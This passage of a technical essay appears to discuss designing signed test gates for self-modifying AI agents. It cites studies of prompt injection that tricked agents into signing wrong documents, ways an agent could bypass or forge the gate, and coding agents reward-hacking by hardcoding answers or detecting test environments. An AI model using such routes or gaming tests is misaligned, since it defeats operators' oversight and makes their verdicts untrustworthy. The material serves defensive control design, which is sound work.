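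Kainan and Hershman put their signer closer to the agent. Software attached to the harness collects the agent's logs and signs a record of the work once the work is complete, and a separate system decides whether to accept it. They advise keeping the logs out of the agent's reach, but report no results from a working system. This design suits an ordinary coding agent better than one that rewrites its harness, since a rewritten harness could omit events before the software records them. The signed record may help people investigate a change, but it can't replace the grader's verdict.

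### Where the key is kept

The key's location determines whether the candidate can steal it. A separate question is who can ask for a signature.

| Arrangement | Can the candidate's code copy the key? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Key inside the test job | Yes | The thief signs any statement until the gate stops trusting the key |
| Separate signing service | Only by breaking into the service | The service signs a false statement on request |
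| Hardware module | No, short of a flaw in the hardware | The module signs a false statement on request |
| Short-lived certificates | Only if it controls the signing job | Someone with the signer's login obtains a certificate |

Storing the signing key inside the test job is the weakest choice and breaks SLSA's rule about secrets. A separate signing service keeps the key on another machine, but it must reliably verify that requests come from the grader. If any program on the network can request a signature, the candidate can get one without stealing the key.

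A hardware module generates the key and never releases it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) shows that this gives little protection when an agent can call the module. The agents in the study had to sign certain documents, but the material they read contained hidden instructions to sign a different one. The module cannot distinguish a request that reflects its owner's wishes from one that reflects an attacker's, a weakness known as the confused-deputy problem.

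With the module in place and all other checks switched off, the attacks got a wrong document signed in 18 of 108 trials (17%). In another 36 trials the key was an ordinary file, and the attacks stole it in 8. The published rate of 18.1% combines both sets of trials. With the full set of protections, none of the 144 attacks succeeded. The main experiments used a software imitation of the hardware, but this hardly affects the result, because the attacks used permitted requests and did not target the hardware's defences. The rates are weak evidence about ordinary agents, because the models were instructed to follow everything they read, and because Sambrook and Sovio left out a fourth model against which only one attack in 48 succeeded.

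To prevent wrong signatures, the operator registered the digest of the document to sign before the agent read anything, and the system refused to sign any other document. Because of this check, there were zero wrong signatures regardless of how the models behaved. Sambrook and Sovio also tried having a language model judge each request. It stopped the substitutions when the wrong file had an unrelated name, but when the name looked like a later version of the right document, it approved the request in all 60 trials.

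A gate can use the same idea, but the operators cannot register the whole statement because nobody knows the verdict in advance. The gate has the candidate's digest before testing begins, so it can send the digest to the signer with the one-time number. The signer can then refuse to sign a verdict on any other candidate. The verdict must reach the signer from the grader, through a channel that the agent and the runner cannot use.

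The verdict key must also be used only to sign verdicts. Sambrook and Sovio warn that ordinary code-signing tools can reach a hardware module directly, bypassing the checks around it. If the agent could use the verdict key to sign its everyday code changes, it would have a second route to the signer.

Sigstore takes a different approach and does away with long-lived keys:

1. The signing job creates a new pair of keys.
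2. It proves its identity through an existing login, such as the one that a CI service gives each job.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the new public key to that identity and expires within minutes.
4. The job signs the statement, and a public transparency log records the signature.
5. The job discards the private key.

No signing key remains for an attacker who breaks in the next day to steal. The gate can still check the statement years later, because the log's timestamp shows whether the job signed it while the certificate was valid. Operators can also use the public log to discover signatures they did not authorize, if someone monitors it. But outsiders can learn from the log when the operators test new versions, which the operators may prefer to keep private.

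The login now needs the protection the key needed before. Every job on the same CI service, including the one that runs the candidate, can obtain a valid certificate for its own identity. The gate therefore has to require the exact identity of the signing workflow. If it accepted any workflow in the operators' organization, the job that runs the candidate could sign its own passing result.

For a private loop, the simplest sound choice is probably a signing service that accepts requests only from the grader and keeps its key in a hardware module. Sigstore is more useful when outsiders need to verify the results or when the operators don't trust themselves to keep a key safe for years.

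### The gate's check

When a candidate arrives, the gate copies it into storage that only the gate can write to and computes its digest. It issues a one-time number and records this number with the digest, the attempt number and a deadline. Once the statement comes back, the gate works through the following steps and refuses the candidate at the first error:

1. Read the envelope. Refuse if it is missing, too large or malformed, or if its payload type is not the one for in-toto statements.
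2. Rebuild the signed bytes from the type and the payload, and check the signature with the verdict signer's public key from the gate's own settings. Refuse if it is invalid, and ignore any key that came with the statement.
3. Read the statement from the bytes just checked. Refuse if the statement type or predicate type is wrong, or if a required field is missing or appears twice.
4. Refuse unless the statement has exactly one subject and its SHA-256 digest equals the digest of the gate's stored copy.
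5. Refuse unless the digests of the test suite, the runner image and the policy are the ones currently in force.
6. Look up the one-time number. Refuse unless the gate issued it for this candidate and this attempt, its deadline has not passed and nobody has used it.
7. Refuse if the signed time is earlier than the moment the gate issued the number or later than the present, or if the operators have revoked the key.
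8. Refuse unless the verdict is "pass", the total is 500 and the number of solved tasks is at least 275.
9. Mark the number as used and switch to the stored copy, in one operation that either succeeds completely or changes nothing.

With Sigstore, step 2 checks the certificate, the signing workflow's identity and the log entry in place of a fixed public key.

Step 8 repeats a calculation the grader has already done, so the gate would catch a faulty grader that wrote "pass" beside a score of 240 out of 500. Step 9 has to be a single operation because two copies of the gate might otherwise accept the same number at the same moment. Installing the stored copy also prevents anyone from changing the files between the check and the switch.

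A general-purpose library covers only part of this list. For example, one function in Sigstore's Rust library checks that a statement has the right types and at least one subject, and that the first subject has a SHA-256 digest. This is enough to recognize statements in Sigstore's own format, but the function cannot check whether the candidate passed the tests the operators require. Operators who treat a library's "valid" result as permission to install would skip steps 5 to 8.

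The program should start with the answer "refuse" and change it only at the end of step 9. The gate then still refuses if the code stops halfway because of a failure the programmer did not foresee, such as an unreachable transparency log, a full disk or a number in the statement that is too large to process. Kainan and Hershman apply the same rule to records of agents' work, where a missing or unverifiable record does not pass.

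Refusing by default also protects against the deletion of statements, which no signature can prevent. An attacker who deletes every statement can stop the agent from changing, but the current version, which has already passed, keeps running. The gate will sometimes refuse legitimate candidates because their statements are missing, for example during a network fault. The operators can resubmit them with a new one-time number, which requires another test run.

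All of these steps are pointless if the agent can switch versions without going through the gate. The program that starts the agent must therefore load it only from the gate's storage. If that program loads the agent from its own workspace instead, a restart is enough to put an untested version into use.

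## Who may change the gate, the tests and the keys?

Only people outside the agent's trust domain should be able to change the gate, the tests and the keys, and none of them should be able to do it alone. The agent may suggest a better test, but that test must not take effect at the same time as the code that benefits from it. These rules are easy to follow while the tests stay the same, but harder when the agent outgrows them and the operators need a new standard.

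### The gate as a reference monitor

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data or other resources. He said that programs must not be able to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, and that it must be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

The gate fails the first requirement if even one route lets a new version take effect without the check.

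The second requirement covers the gate's settings as well as its code. An agent that could replace the signer's public key with its own could sign its own passing test results without changing the gate's code. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes a design for approving agents' engineering work that keeps such settings where the candidate cannot change them. The design is still a proposal, and its tests check only whether the software follows its own rules.

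The third requirement is a reason to limit the gate to checks on signatures, digests and numbers, which fit in a short program that a person can read in full. A grader for 500 tasks is too long for that, so it should run separately. A bug in one task's grading code can then produce a wrong verdict but cannot switch off the gate's other checks. The gate also should not use a language model to decide doubtful cases, because nobody can test how the model responds to every candidate.

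### Routes around the gate

Direct deployment is the most obvious way around the gate. Someone with access to the production machine, or a script that contains a forgotten password, copies new files to the machine and restarts the agent.

Some programs use hot reloading, which means they watch their own files and load any change without a restart. If an agent can write to the folder from which it loads prompts or tools, each edit takes effect immediately. Operators can prevent this by making the admitted version read-only and having the agent edit a separate copy.

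The archive of earlier versions is a less visible route, because the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents choose parents from all working versions in it. A version that the gate refused can therefore still write its successors. Keeping refused versions out of the archive would prevent this, but weak versions can have strong descendants. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive from HyperAgents and let each version replace the last, the median score on one task, predicting which research papers a conference had accepted, stayed at 0, compared with 0.710 with the archive. Operators can instead keep refused versions as parents, run them only in isolation and send every descendant through the gate.

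The scores used to choose parents must then come from the grader's own records. HyperAgents weights parents with the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, but replaces the fixed 0.5 with m, the average of the three best scores in the archive.

Suppose the three best versions all score 0.50 and have the same number of children, so each is equally likely to become a parent. If the archive recorded a false 0.80 for one of them, m would rise to 0.60. That version would get 3.3 times the weight of each of the other two, partly because the higher m would lower their weights.

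Inherited memory can carry instructions past the gate. In HyperAgents, some versions began to keep notes for their successors. One note recorded that an edit had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers, and another described a new approach that rejected borderline papers by default. Wang and colleagues call the passing on of memory and records "propagation" and treat it as a separate place where tampering can occur. A gate checks inherited memory only if that memory is part of the candidate.

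Administrators can usually override the gate, and sometimes they have to, for example to withdraw a harmful version at night. Koch's design limits each exception to one exact candidate and a fixed period. Overriding the gate to restore an earlier admitted version is much safer than overriding it to install an untested one, so the operators can make restoring easy and require a second person only for untested versions.

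### Protected branches and admission control

Existing platforms can close some of these routes. On GitHub, administrators can protect a branch so that changes enter it only through pull requests that meet certain conditions. One condition is a required status check, a named result that must be successful before anyone can merge the change.

A check's name alone is weak protection. According to GitHub's documentation, anyone with write access to a repository can set the result of any status check in it, so an agent that can push code could report a pass under the gate's name. Administrators can prevent this by tying the check to one GitHub App, a registered program with its own credentials. GitHub then ignores results from other sources. The gate should hold these credentials and report success only after checking the signed statement.

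Three other details of GitHub's rules matter here:

- By default, the rules do not bind administrators. The operators have to remove that exemption and give the agent's account no administrator rights.
- A skipped job counts as successful, so a required check that is an ordinary workflow job can pass without running.
- The default branch may have changed since the test, in which case the merged files differ from the tested ones. Requiring an up-to-date branch before merging prevents this.

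A protected branch has no effect on a machine that loads the agent from somewhere else. Admission control adds a check at deployment. In Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, an admission controller inspects requests to create or change resources before Kubernetes carries them out. Koch lists tools that can refuse a container unless its image has the required signatures and attestations. These tools act as a gate only when they are set to refuse containers, not when they are set just to warn or keep a record. Operators must also configure Kubernetes to refuse requests when the controller is unreachable, and prevent the agent from editing that configuration.

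| Route | Protected branch | Admission control | What else the operators need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct push to the main code | Closes it | No effect | Check tied to the gate's own app |
| Direct deployment | No effect | Closes it for containers started through Kubernetes | No other way to start the agent |
| Hot reloading | No effect | No effect | Read-only files for the running version |
| Archive of parents | No effect | No effect | Isolation, and scores from the grader |
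| Inherited memory | No effect | No effect | Memory included in the candidate |
| Administrator override | Closes it only if the rules bind administrators | Closes it only if administrators cannot switch it off alone | A second person and a time limit |

Koch also recommends checking again immediately before a change takes effect. If a candidate passes the check at the merge on Monday and the operators raise the threshold on Wednesday, a check at the merge alone would let the candidate be deployed on Thursday under the old policy.

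### Separation of duty

Once these routes are closed, the people who can change the gate itself remain a risk. David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* describes how businesses limit this kind of risk by dividing a transaction among several employees. One orders the goods, another confirms their arrival and a third approves the payment, so no single employee can pay for goods that never came. In Clark and Wilson's model for computers, whoever certifies a program that changes protected data may not also run it.

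The same division can apply to a test gate:

| Change | Who may propose it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code, prompts and memory | The agent | The gate, on a signed pass |
| Tests and expected answers | Test authors, or the agent as a suggestion | Two people who did not write the change |
| The threshold and other policy | The operators | Two people, before they see results that it would affect |
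| The gate's code and settings | Its maintainers | Two people, at least one of whom does not maintain it |
| The signing key | The person who looks after it | A second person, who enters the new public key in the gate |

The rule for keys prevents one person from both creating a private key and making the gate trust it. After a key change, the gate should accept only the new key for new submissions. Investigators can keep the old public key to check old statements.

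The timing of policy changes matters because someone who has seen a score of 274 can find a reason to set the threshold at 274. Koch's design freezes the requirements, the acceptance criteria and the policy once verification begins. People can propose changes for the next round but cannot weaken the criteria in the current one.

An agent's review, including one by a second copy of the same agent, can help the two human approvers find problems, but it should not replace either person's approval. Koch notes that a fresh reviewing session may reduce confirmation bias but does not create organizational independence. Two copies that use the same model are likely to miss the same flaws, and an instruction that misleads one may mislead the other.

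### When the tests stop discriminating

A fixed suite gives every version the same standard, but it eventually becomes too easy. Suppose an agent solves 98% of the 500 tasks, or 490 on average, and an edit halves its failures, raising the average to 495. With a threshold of 497, an unchanged agent would pass about 1% of the time, but the improved version would pass only about 26% of the time, so the gate would usually reject a large improvement. Lowering the threshold to 495 would not help much, because an unchanged agent would then pass about 7% of the time and the improved version would still fail nearly 40% of the time.

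Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of saturation in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*. One agent wrote research papers and another reviewed them. When the reviewer stayed fixed, the search ended with a writer that got all 75 of its papers accepted. Of the human-written papers used for comparison, only half were accepted. If a reviewer accepts everything, the search cannot use its decisions to pick the better of two writers.

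The operators have four main options:

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | Scores remain comparable | It stops distinguishing strong versions |
| Updates approved by one person | The standard can keep up with the agent | One mistaken or deceived reviewer is enough to weaken it |
| Updates approved by two people | One reviewer's error is not enough | It is slower, and both may miss a subtle flaw |
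| Evaluators that evolve with the agent | The standard can change without waiting for people | The agent influences its own standard |

### HyperAgents keeps its evaluator fixed

HyperAgents shows how much of itself an agent can edit without controlling its evaluation. Each version of the agent has a part that solves tasks and a part that writes the next edit. Zhang and colleagues let the agent change both, including prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of calls to the model. In the main experiments, they kept five things fixed: the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model, the number of rounds and the method for choosing parent versions.

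Agents benefited from being able to edit the procedure that writes their edits. Zhang and colleagues moved agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the median gain on held-out problems was 0.620 when they transferred only the part that writes edits, 0.100 when they transferred only the part that solves tasks, and zero when they transferred neither. The agents had become better at improving agents, although none of them could change the evaluator.

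This weakens the argument that a self-improving agent needs to edit its own standard, at least until the tests saturate. But a fixed evaluator does not prevent every kind of gaming. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can still exploit the training tasks when the final test tasks are hidden, and the audit by Wang and colleagues flagged 73.6% of the system's iterations. Zhang and colleagues name editable evaluation as future work, but note that keeping evaluation fixed improves safety.

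### The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators

The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes further. An editing agent can change both the agents that do the tasks and the learned evaluators that judge them, but the code that runs the search and records the scores stays fixed. The search works in periods called epochs:

1. The system freezes one evaluator, which scores every task agent during the epoch.
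2. Meanwhile, the search produces challengers to that evaluator and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger takes over if it beats the current evaluator on the anchor. A tie leaves the current one in place.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It scores old agents again only when the search returns to them.

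The comparison in step 3 favours well-tested evaluators. If an evaluator gave S right and F wrong answers on the anchor, its score is

the 5% quantile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

An evaluator's score is a cautious estimate of its true accuracy, and is lower when there is less evidence. A challenger with 9 right answers out of 10 scores about 0.64, so it does not replace an evaluator with 80 out of 100, which scores about 0.73.

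Even so, a replacement can make the evaluator worse. Let Q be an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, and suppose every estimate is within η of it. The winner has the highest estimate, so

Q(new) ≥ estimate(new) − η ≥ estimate(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

With errors of up to 5 percentage points, a replacement could therefore lose up to 10 points. The guarantee also covers only accuracy on the anchor, which may differ from accuracy on the agents' later output.

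Adopting a new test suite behind a signed gate also invalidates the old passes. The operators should test the running version on the new suite as well, because its score on the old suite isn't comparable with a candidate's score on the new one.

The reported gains are promising but rest on few tasks. On DeepSWE, the best coder from the Red Queen search solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), against 21 (75.0%) for a search with fixed evaluation, with only one run of each search. In paper writing, average acceptance rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but four AI reviewers made those decisions and no human reviewer saw the papers.

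The strongest reason for caution is the evaluators' error rates. On DeepSWE, a learned reviewer judged the coder's work in addition to the benchmark's fixed tests. Iacob and colleagues compared the reviewers' decisions with the test results. The first six promoted reviewers accepted 121 of the 136 failing patches (sets of code changes) they judged, or 89%. The last accepted only 21% of failing patches but also rejected 65% of passing ones. Although each promotion had improved the score on the anchor, none of these reviewers would have been fit to decide alone which version takes over.

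The agent also influences its standard directly. The coder and the reviewer share a workspace, and 83% of the accepted code changes on DeepSWE affected shared code or both roles. An edit that helps the coder could also make the reviewer more lenient towards that coder's habits, even with no intent to cheat. In paper review, a reviewer from the fixed-evaluation search showed this kind of bias, accepting AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. The Red Queen search countered it by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer treated both kinds about equally, but it was 80% accurate on human papers, compared with 88% for the lenient reviewer.

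Iacob and colleagues insist that known answers must remain part of the criterion, because otherwise the evaluation could drift. They acknowledge that relying on known answers ties the evaluation to what it can already measure. For a signed gate, it makes sense to let evolving evaluators guide the search and suggest harder tests while people approve the suite that decides admission, so that a poor evaluator can waste computing time but cannot install a version.

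### One change to the code and a test

Suppose, for simplicity, that repeated runs always give the same results. The running version solves 250 of the 500 tasks, and the policy requires a new version to solve 25 more, or 275. The agent can read the task descriptions but not the expected answers. It proposes a single change that improves its search tool and replaces one test, which it considers wrong. The new version solves 274 tasks with the old test and 275 with the replacement. If the gate accepted the combined change, the new version would be admitted only because the agent had replaced a test.

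The system rejects the combined change because a candidate may not contain tests. The agent then submits the two parts separately.

The grader judges the code by the current suite, including the disputed test. The new version solves 274 tasks and fails.

Two people review the proposed test. They compare the old test with the task description and run it on solutions that they know to be right or wrong. If they find that the agent is right and the old test rejects a valid solution, they should still not add the agent's replacement to the hidden suite, because the agent knows its expected answer and could store it in a later version of itself. Instead, they write a corrected test with new inputs and put the agent's test in the practice set.

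The operators enter the corrected suite's new digest in the policy and run the current version on the suite. If the current version also solves the corrected task, its score rises to 251 and the threshold rises to 276. The agent can resubmit its code, but the code solves only 275 tasks and fails again. The old test was unfair to both versions, so correcting it is no evidence that the new version is better. If only the new version solved the corrected task, the threshold would stay at 275 and the new version would pass.

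When a change adds an ability, such as support for another programming language, the current suite still checks whether the new code has damaged existing abilities. The agent's tests for the new language can go into the practice set at once. People write separate hidden tests for it, which count only after the operators approve the next suite.

Even accurate suggestions can bias the suite over time. An agent has a reason to report tests that wrongly fail it, but not tests that wrongly pass it. If people correct only what it reports, its scores will rise even if its work doesn't improve. The reviewers should also check a random sample of the tests that the agent passes.

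## What does a genuine pass fail to show?

A genuine pass shows that one exact version reached the required score on one set of tests. The version may have passed by luck or because the tests measure the wrong thing, and may still be no better than the one it replaces. It may also behave differently once it is in use, even though its files have not changed.

### The best of 100 equal versions

Suppose an agent has an independent 50% chance of solving each of the 500 tasks. Its score then varies between runs with a standard error, or typical deviation, of

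√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. Now the agent proposes 100 new versions, all exactly as good as itself. If their scores vary independently, the best one will on average score about 2.5 standard errors too high, which is 5.6 points. The operators would see about 55.6% from a version that really solves 50%.

A gate that requires a 3-point gain, or 265 tasks, passes each of these versions between 9 and 10% of the time. Over 100 attempts, the chance that none passes is less than one in 10,000. With the threshold of 275 tasks from the earlier example, only about one worthless version in 70 passes, but the chance of at least one pass in 100 attempts is still 76%.

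Real loops differ from this simplified case. If an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, its score varies less between reruns. The versions also share most of their code and face the same tasks, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and 100 versions have fewer than 100 independent chances to get lucky. However, later versions build on the ones that passed, so edits that happen to suit these 500 tasks can accumulate.

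Retrying a single version raises its chance of passing in the same way. A version with a 20% chance of passing each run has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of passing at least once in ten runs. Operators sometimes have to repeat a run because of a network fault, so they need a rule, set in advance, for which runs count.

### Counting attempts and sealing scores

If the operators log every attempt, they can correct for how many there were. To keep the chance of admitting any worthless version below 5% over 100 attempts, they can allow each attempt an error probability of 0.05%, which raises the threshold from 265 tasks to 288. The higher threshold also rejects more real improvements. A version that really solves 55% of tasks would reach 265 in about 83% of runs, but 288 in only 13%.

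Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose strict bookkeeping for a similar problem. Their Discovery Certification Protocol audits results that AI research agents claim to have found. Its main rules for the test are:

- The auditors register the task, model, budget, scoring rule and number of attempts before the first run.
- The agent commits to its final output before anyone reveals the private scores.
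- Every attempt that starts stays in the record, including timeouts, invalid outputs and infrastructure failures.
- Every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed error allowance, even if nobody completes it.

In a formal audit, an independent authority would hold the sealed test and secure the records before the run. This would expose missing attempts or early access to the private scores. A signed gate already fixes the candidate's digest before testing, but an outside record of the start of each run would add protection against operators who hide failed runs.

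The protocol also includes a check on whether the agent's research was necessary for its result. Fresh agents receive the same model, budget and starting information, but none of the measurements that the first agent collected. If a single one reaches the claimed level, the claim fails. If none of n agents does, the chance that another would is at most

1 − α^(1/n)

with confidence 1 − α. For 96 agents and α = 0.01, this limit is 4.7%. Operators of a gate could adapt the check by rerunning the unchanged agent. If its reruns often reach the candidate's score, luck is enough to explain the score. The drawback is that 96 reruns of a 500-task suite mean 48,000 more task attempts.

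Ning and colleagues applied the protocol to a data-analysis problem based on measurements of yacht hulls. The audited agent scored 0.77, and the best of 96 fresh agents scored 0.46. In a packing problem, a fresh agent beat the audited result, which refuted the claim. Only nine of 30 new yacht runs that did receive measurements came close enough to the original score to count as reaching it. An honest high score on a sealed test can therefore exceed what the same procedure usually achieves. Ning and colleagues ran these audits themselves and issued no formal certificates, so nobody has yet tested how well the protocol works against a deceptive party.

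### New tests, or less information from old ones

If the operators use new hidden tasks for every decision, later versions cannot adapt to the old ones. A worthless version can still pass by luck, but the operators can confirm a pass by testing the version again on new tasks. A worthless version would reach 265 on both of two separate sets only about 1% of the time.

In a demonstration by Wu and colleagues, an image classifier scored 0.43 points higher than its predecessor during development. On 25,000 newly drawn comparisons, it scored 0.02 points lower, and the system kept the predecessor. Images are easy to draw from a large pool, but new coding tasks are harder to get because people have to write them and check their tests.

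If new tasks are too expensive, operators can reuse the old ones and limit what the results reveal. Machine-learning competitions have the same problem, since contestants submit many entries and adjust them to the published scores. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow in proportion to √k after k submissions, according to Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*. Their remedy, the Ladder mechanism, publishes fewer scores:

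1. The organizers choose a margin, such as 5 points, and keep the best published score.
2. If a new entry beats that score by more than the margin, they publish its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, they publish the old score again.

If the best published score is 50%, an entry that scores 54% leaves it unchanged, while an entry that scores 56% raises it to 55%. Contestants cannot learn from small fluctuations because they never see them.

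Blum and Hardt prove that, with n test examples and k submissions, a suitable margin keeps the error of the best published score to the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). They also prove that no method can do better than the order of √(log k / n). These formulas describe how the error shrinks on large test sets. On a test set of only 500 tasks, with 100 versions and a 5-point margin, Blum and Hardt's explicit bound allows an error of about 50 points. Guaranteeing an error below 5 points at 95% confidence would take about 280,000 tasks. The Ladder does better in practice than this worst case, and its scores stayed nearly unbiased in a simulated attack that badly distorted an ordinary leaderboard.

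In a self-modification loop, the Ladder would also limit how often versions pass by luck. Once a lucky version has raised the published score to 55%, the next version must score above 60% to pass, which an agent that really solves 50% of tasks will almost never do. But a version that really solves 55% would then pass only about 1% of the time. Operators can correct the inflated score by testing the admitted version again on new tasks.

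The whole loop should also share one record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the Ladder needs proportionally more test examples as one participant holds more accounts. Parallel branches of an agent, each with its own best score, would have the same effect as extra accounts.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes another approach, the reusable holdout. The agent may study its results on a practice set without limit, and an algorithm compares each practice score with the score on a hidden set. If the two are close, the agent receives only a confirmation. If they differ, it receives the hidden score with random noise added. The number of comparisons the algorithm can handle grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the practice scores are misleading only a limited number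 of times. The agent gets less precise feedback, and both sets must be random samples from the same source.

Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument that applies directly to a gate. If an agent has learned at most b bits about the hidden tasks, there are at most 2^b different things it could have learned, and so at most 2^b versions it could end up with. For any one version chosen in advance, the chance that its score on 500 random tasks is too high by more than ε is at most e^(−1000ε²). The chance that the final version's score is that misleading is therefore at most

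2^b × e^(−1000ε²)

Setting this to 5% gives the largest overstatement that the argument cannot rule out:

| What the agent has learned from the hidden tasks | Possible overstatement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 points |
| 80 decisions, of which at most three were passes | 12 points |
| 80 decisions in any combination | 24 points |
| 80 total scores | 71 points |
| 80 sets of results for each task | no useful limit |

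Typical errors should be much smaller than these limits. But the table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens when the gate returns more than its decision. It also shows that rare passes reveal less than frequent ones.

### Tests that allow early stopping

Running 500 tasks is wasteful if the result is clear after 100. But with an ordinary significance test, each check of the results is another chance to pass by luck, so stopping when they look favourable raises the error rate. Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate no matter how often the operators check.

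ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, describes such a test for self-modifying agents. The current version and the candidate attempt the same tasks, and the test ignores every task that both solve or both fail. It treats the others as bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and changes it after each decisive task:

only the candidate solves it: multiply the stake by 1.5

only the current version solves it: multiply the stake by 0.5

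The gate admits the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20, for example after eight wins in a row. If the candidate is no better, it wins at most half of these bets, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%.

ZayxShawn tried this on small language models that revised their own prompts for school mathematics, and compared it with the usual rule of keeping any change that scores higher on the same 40 questions. When no large improvement was available, the usual rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run on average, and 72 to 100% of those changes showed no gain on 120 other questions. The betting test adopted fewer than one change per run. When a large improvement was available, the betting test found it and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule. A paired test with a fixed number of questions did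 about as well, so most of the benefit came from requiring real evidence, not from stopping early. ZayxShawn used models with at most 3 billion parameters and three to five runs per setting, so the rates may differ for larger agents that edit code.

The test can also miss modest improvements. With these multipliers, the stake grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the decisive tasks. A candidate that solves 55% of tasks, tested against a version that solves 50%, wins only 55% of the decisive tasks if their successes are independent. Smaller bets can detect this gain, but would typically need about 600 decisive tasks, or 1,200 tasks in all. The test is easier to pass if the two versions mostly solve the same tasks, because fewer tasks are then decisive and a candidate with the same 5-point gain wins a larger share of them.

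The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so one hundred worthless candidates could produce up to five false passes on average. The limit also assumes that a worthless candidate has no advantage on the test's tasks, which may be untrue if earlier results on the same tasks shaped the candidate. ZayxShawn's evidence that reusing tasks does little harm is experimental.

Wu and colleagues set one error budget for a whole run, shared by all the candidates. Failed and interrupted attempts use up some of it, and a restart must not reset it. In the simulation where brief comparisons often adopted useless changes, the budgeted test adopted none in 2,000 runs, but it needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations as the brief comparisons. A plain 5% test of each candidate also made no errors in that simulation and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the budgeted test.

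In another set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false adoption from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all of the adoptions it prevented were harmless, and it also rejected more real improvements. For most loops, testing each candidate on fresh tasks therefore looks like the better choice. A budget for the whole run makes more sense if even one false adoption would do serious harm.

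*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines both ideas in a design from the bank JPMorgan Chase for self-modifying agents. Each edit to the harness must pass an anytime-valid comparison with the previous version, and each successive edit gets a smaller share of the total error budget. The design also makes a deduction because a new version may change the work it later receives. Each part rests on published results, but Sengupta does not claim to prove that the combination is safe.

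If operators set the design's tolerance above zero, the gate can also admit slightly worse versions, and many small losses could add up. Wu and colleagues point to research on medical prediction models that calls this kind of decline "bio-creep".

Sengupta's experiments do not show whether the gate works. On 52 SWE-bench tasks, the complete system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. But these runs left out the gate for harness edits to save time. Each result also comes from a single run, and two runs of an unchanged agent could easily differ by four or five tasks.

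### When the tests reward the wrong thing

More careful statistics do not help if the tests accept bad solutions or reject good ones. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) studied how effectively hidden tests expose coding agents that take shortcuts. They gave three agents 154 hard programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The agents could read and edit the visible test cases and the script that ran them. Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten cases, and did not tell the agents about them.

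The hidden cases were meant to catch solutions written only for the visible ones. On the 145 problems with sound tests, nine solutions passed all the visible cases but failed a hidden one. Human reviewers judged that four of these were honest attempts that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly, two were reward hacking, and three relied on rules of thumb that did not solve the problem in general. Three more solutions that relied on such rules passed the hidden cases too. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added little when a language model already read and judged the solutions.

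That conclusion is about detecting cheating, which is not the main purpose of a gate. A gate should fail an honest program that misses an unusual case, so the four honest failures are not false alarms for a gate. The three bad solutions that passed everything are a problem. They passed because the hidden cases came from the same collection as the visible ones and missed the same kinds of error. One solution in the study computed the answer for small inputs and printed 0 for all large ones. If 0 were correct for 90% of the inputs, this program would pass ten random hidden cases 35% of the time. If 0 were correct for every large input in the collection, no random split would expose it. Hidden tests therefore need inputs from a separate source, preferably people who have not seen the visible tests.

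Gabor and colleagues also found faulty tests in at least nine of the 154 problems. Some accepted only one answer although the problem allowed several, and others broke the problem's rules. In one case, the first part of the answer could be any positive whole number, but the test accepted only 20250126, so an honest agent could hardly pass it. These faults seem to encourage cheating. The three agents wrote fixed answers to test cases into their programs on two to four of the nine faulty problems, compared with at most 2.1% of the sound ones. However, nine problems are a small sample, and the models date from 2025.

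At the same rate, a suite of 500 tasks would contain about 29 faulty ones, more than the 25 extra tasks that the gate requires. An agent that had learned the arbitrary answers, perhaps because the benchmark was public when its model was trained, could pass the gate on those tasks alone. Tests can also be too weak, like those in the 34 SplitBench tasks that failed to stop an attacker. Before relying on a suite, operators should have people check that each test accepts several valid solutions and rejects plausible wrong ones.

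Even accurate tests can miss rare harm. Suppose a new version solves 280 tasks but deletes a user's files in one job out of 1,000. The fault would have only a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 500 tests, and it would affect the verdict only if a test checked for missing files. A higher average score cannot rule out this kind of damage, and Wu and colleagues say their statistical guarantee does not cover catastrophic losses.

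### The same files can behave differently

The digest shows that the admitted files are the tested ones, but the same files can behave differently elsewhere. A program can check the date, the name of its machine or whether it has network access, and act accordingly. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and fully controlled emissions only during them.

A candidate can depend on the test environment without any plan to do so. Gabor and colleagues classify a program that reads its answers from the test file as reward hacking, and it fails wherever that file is missing. Selecting versions by test score does not remove such code.

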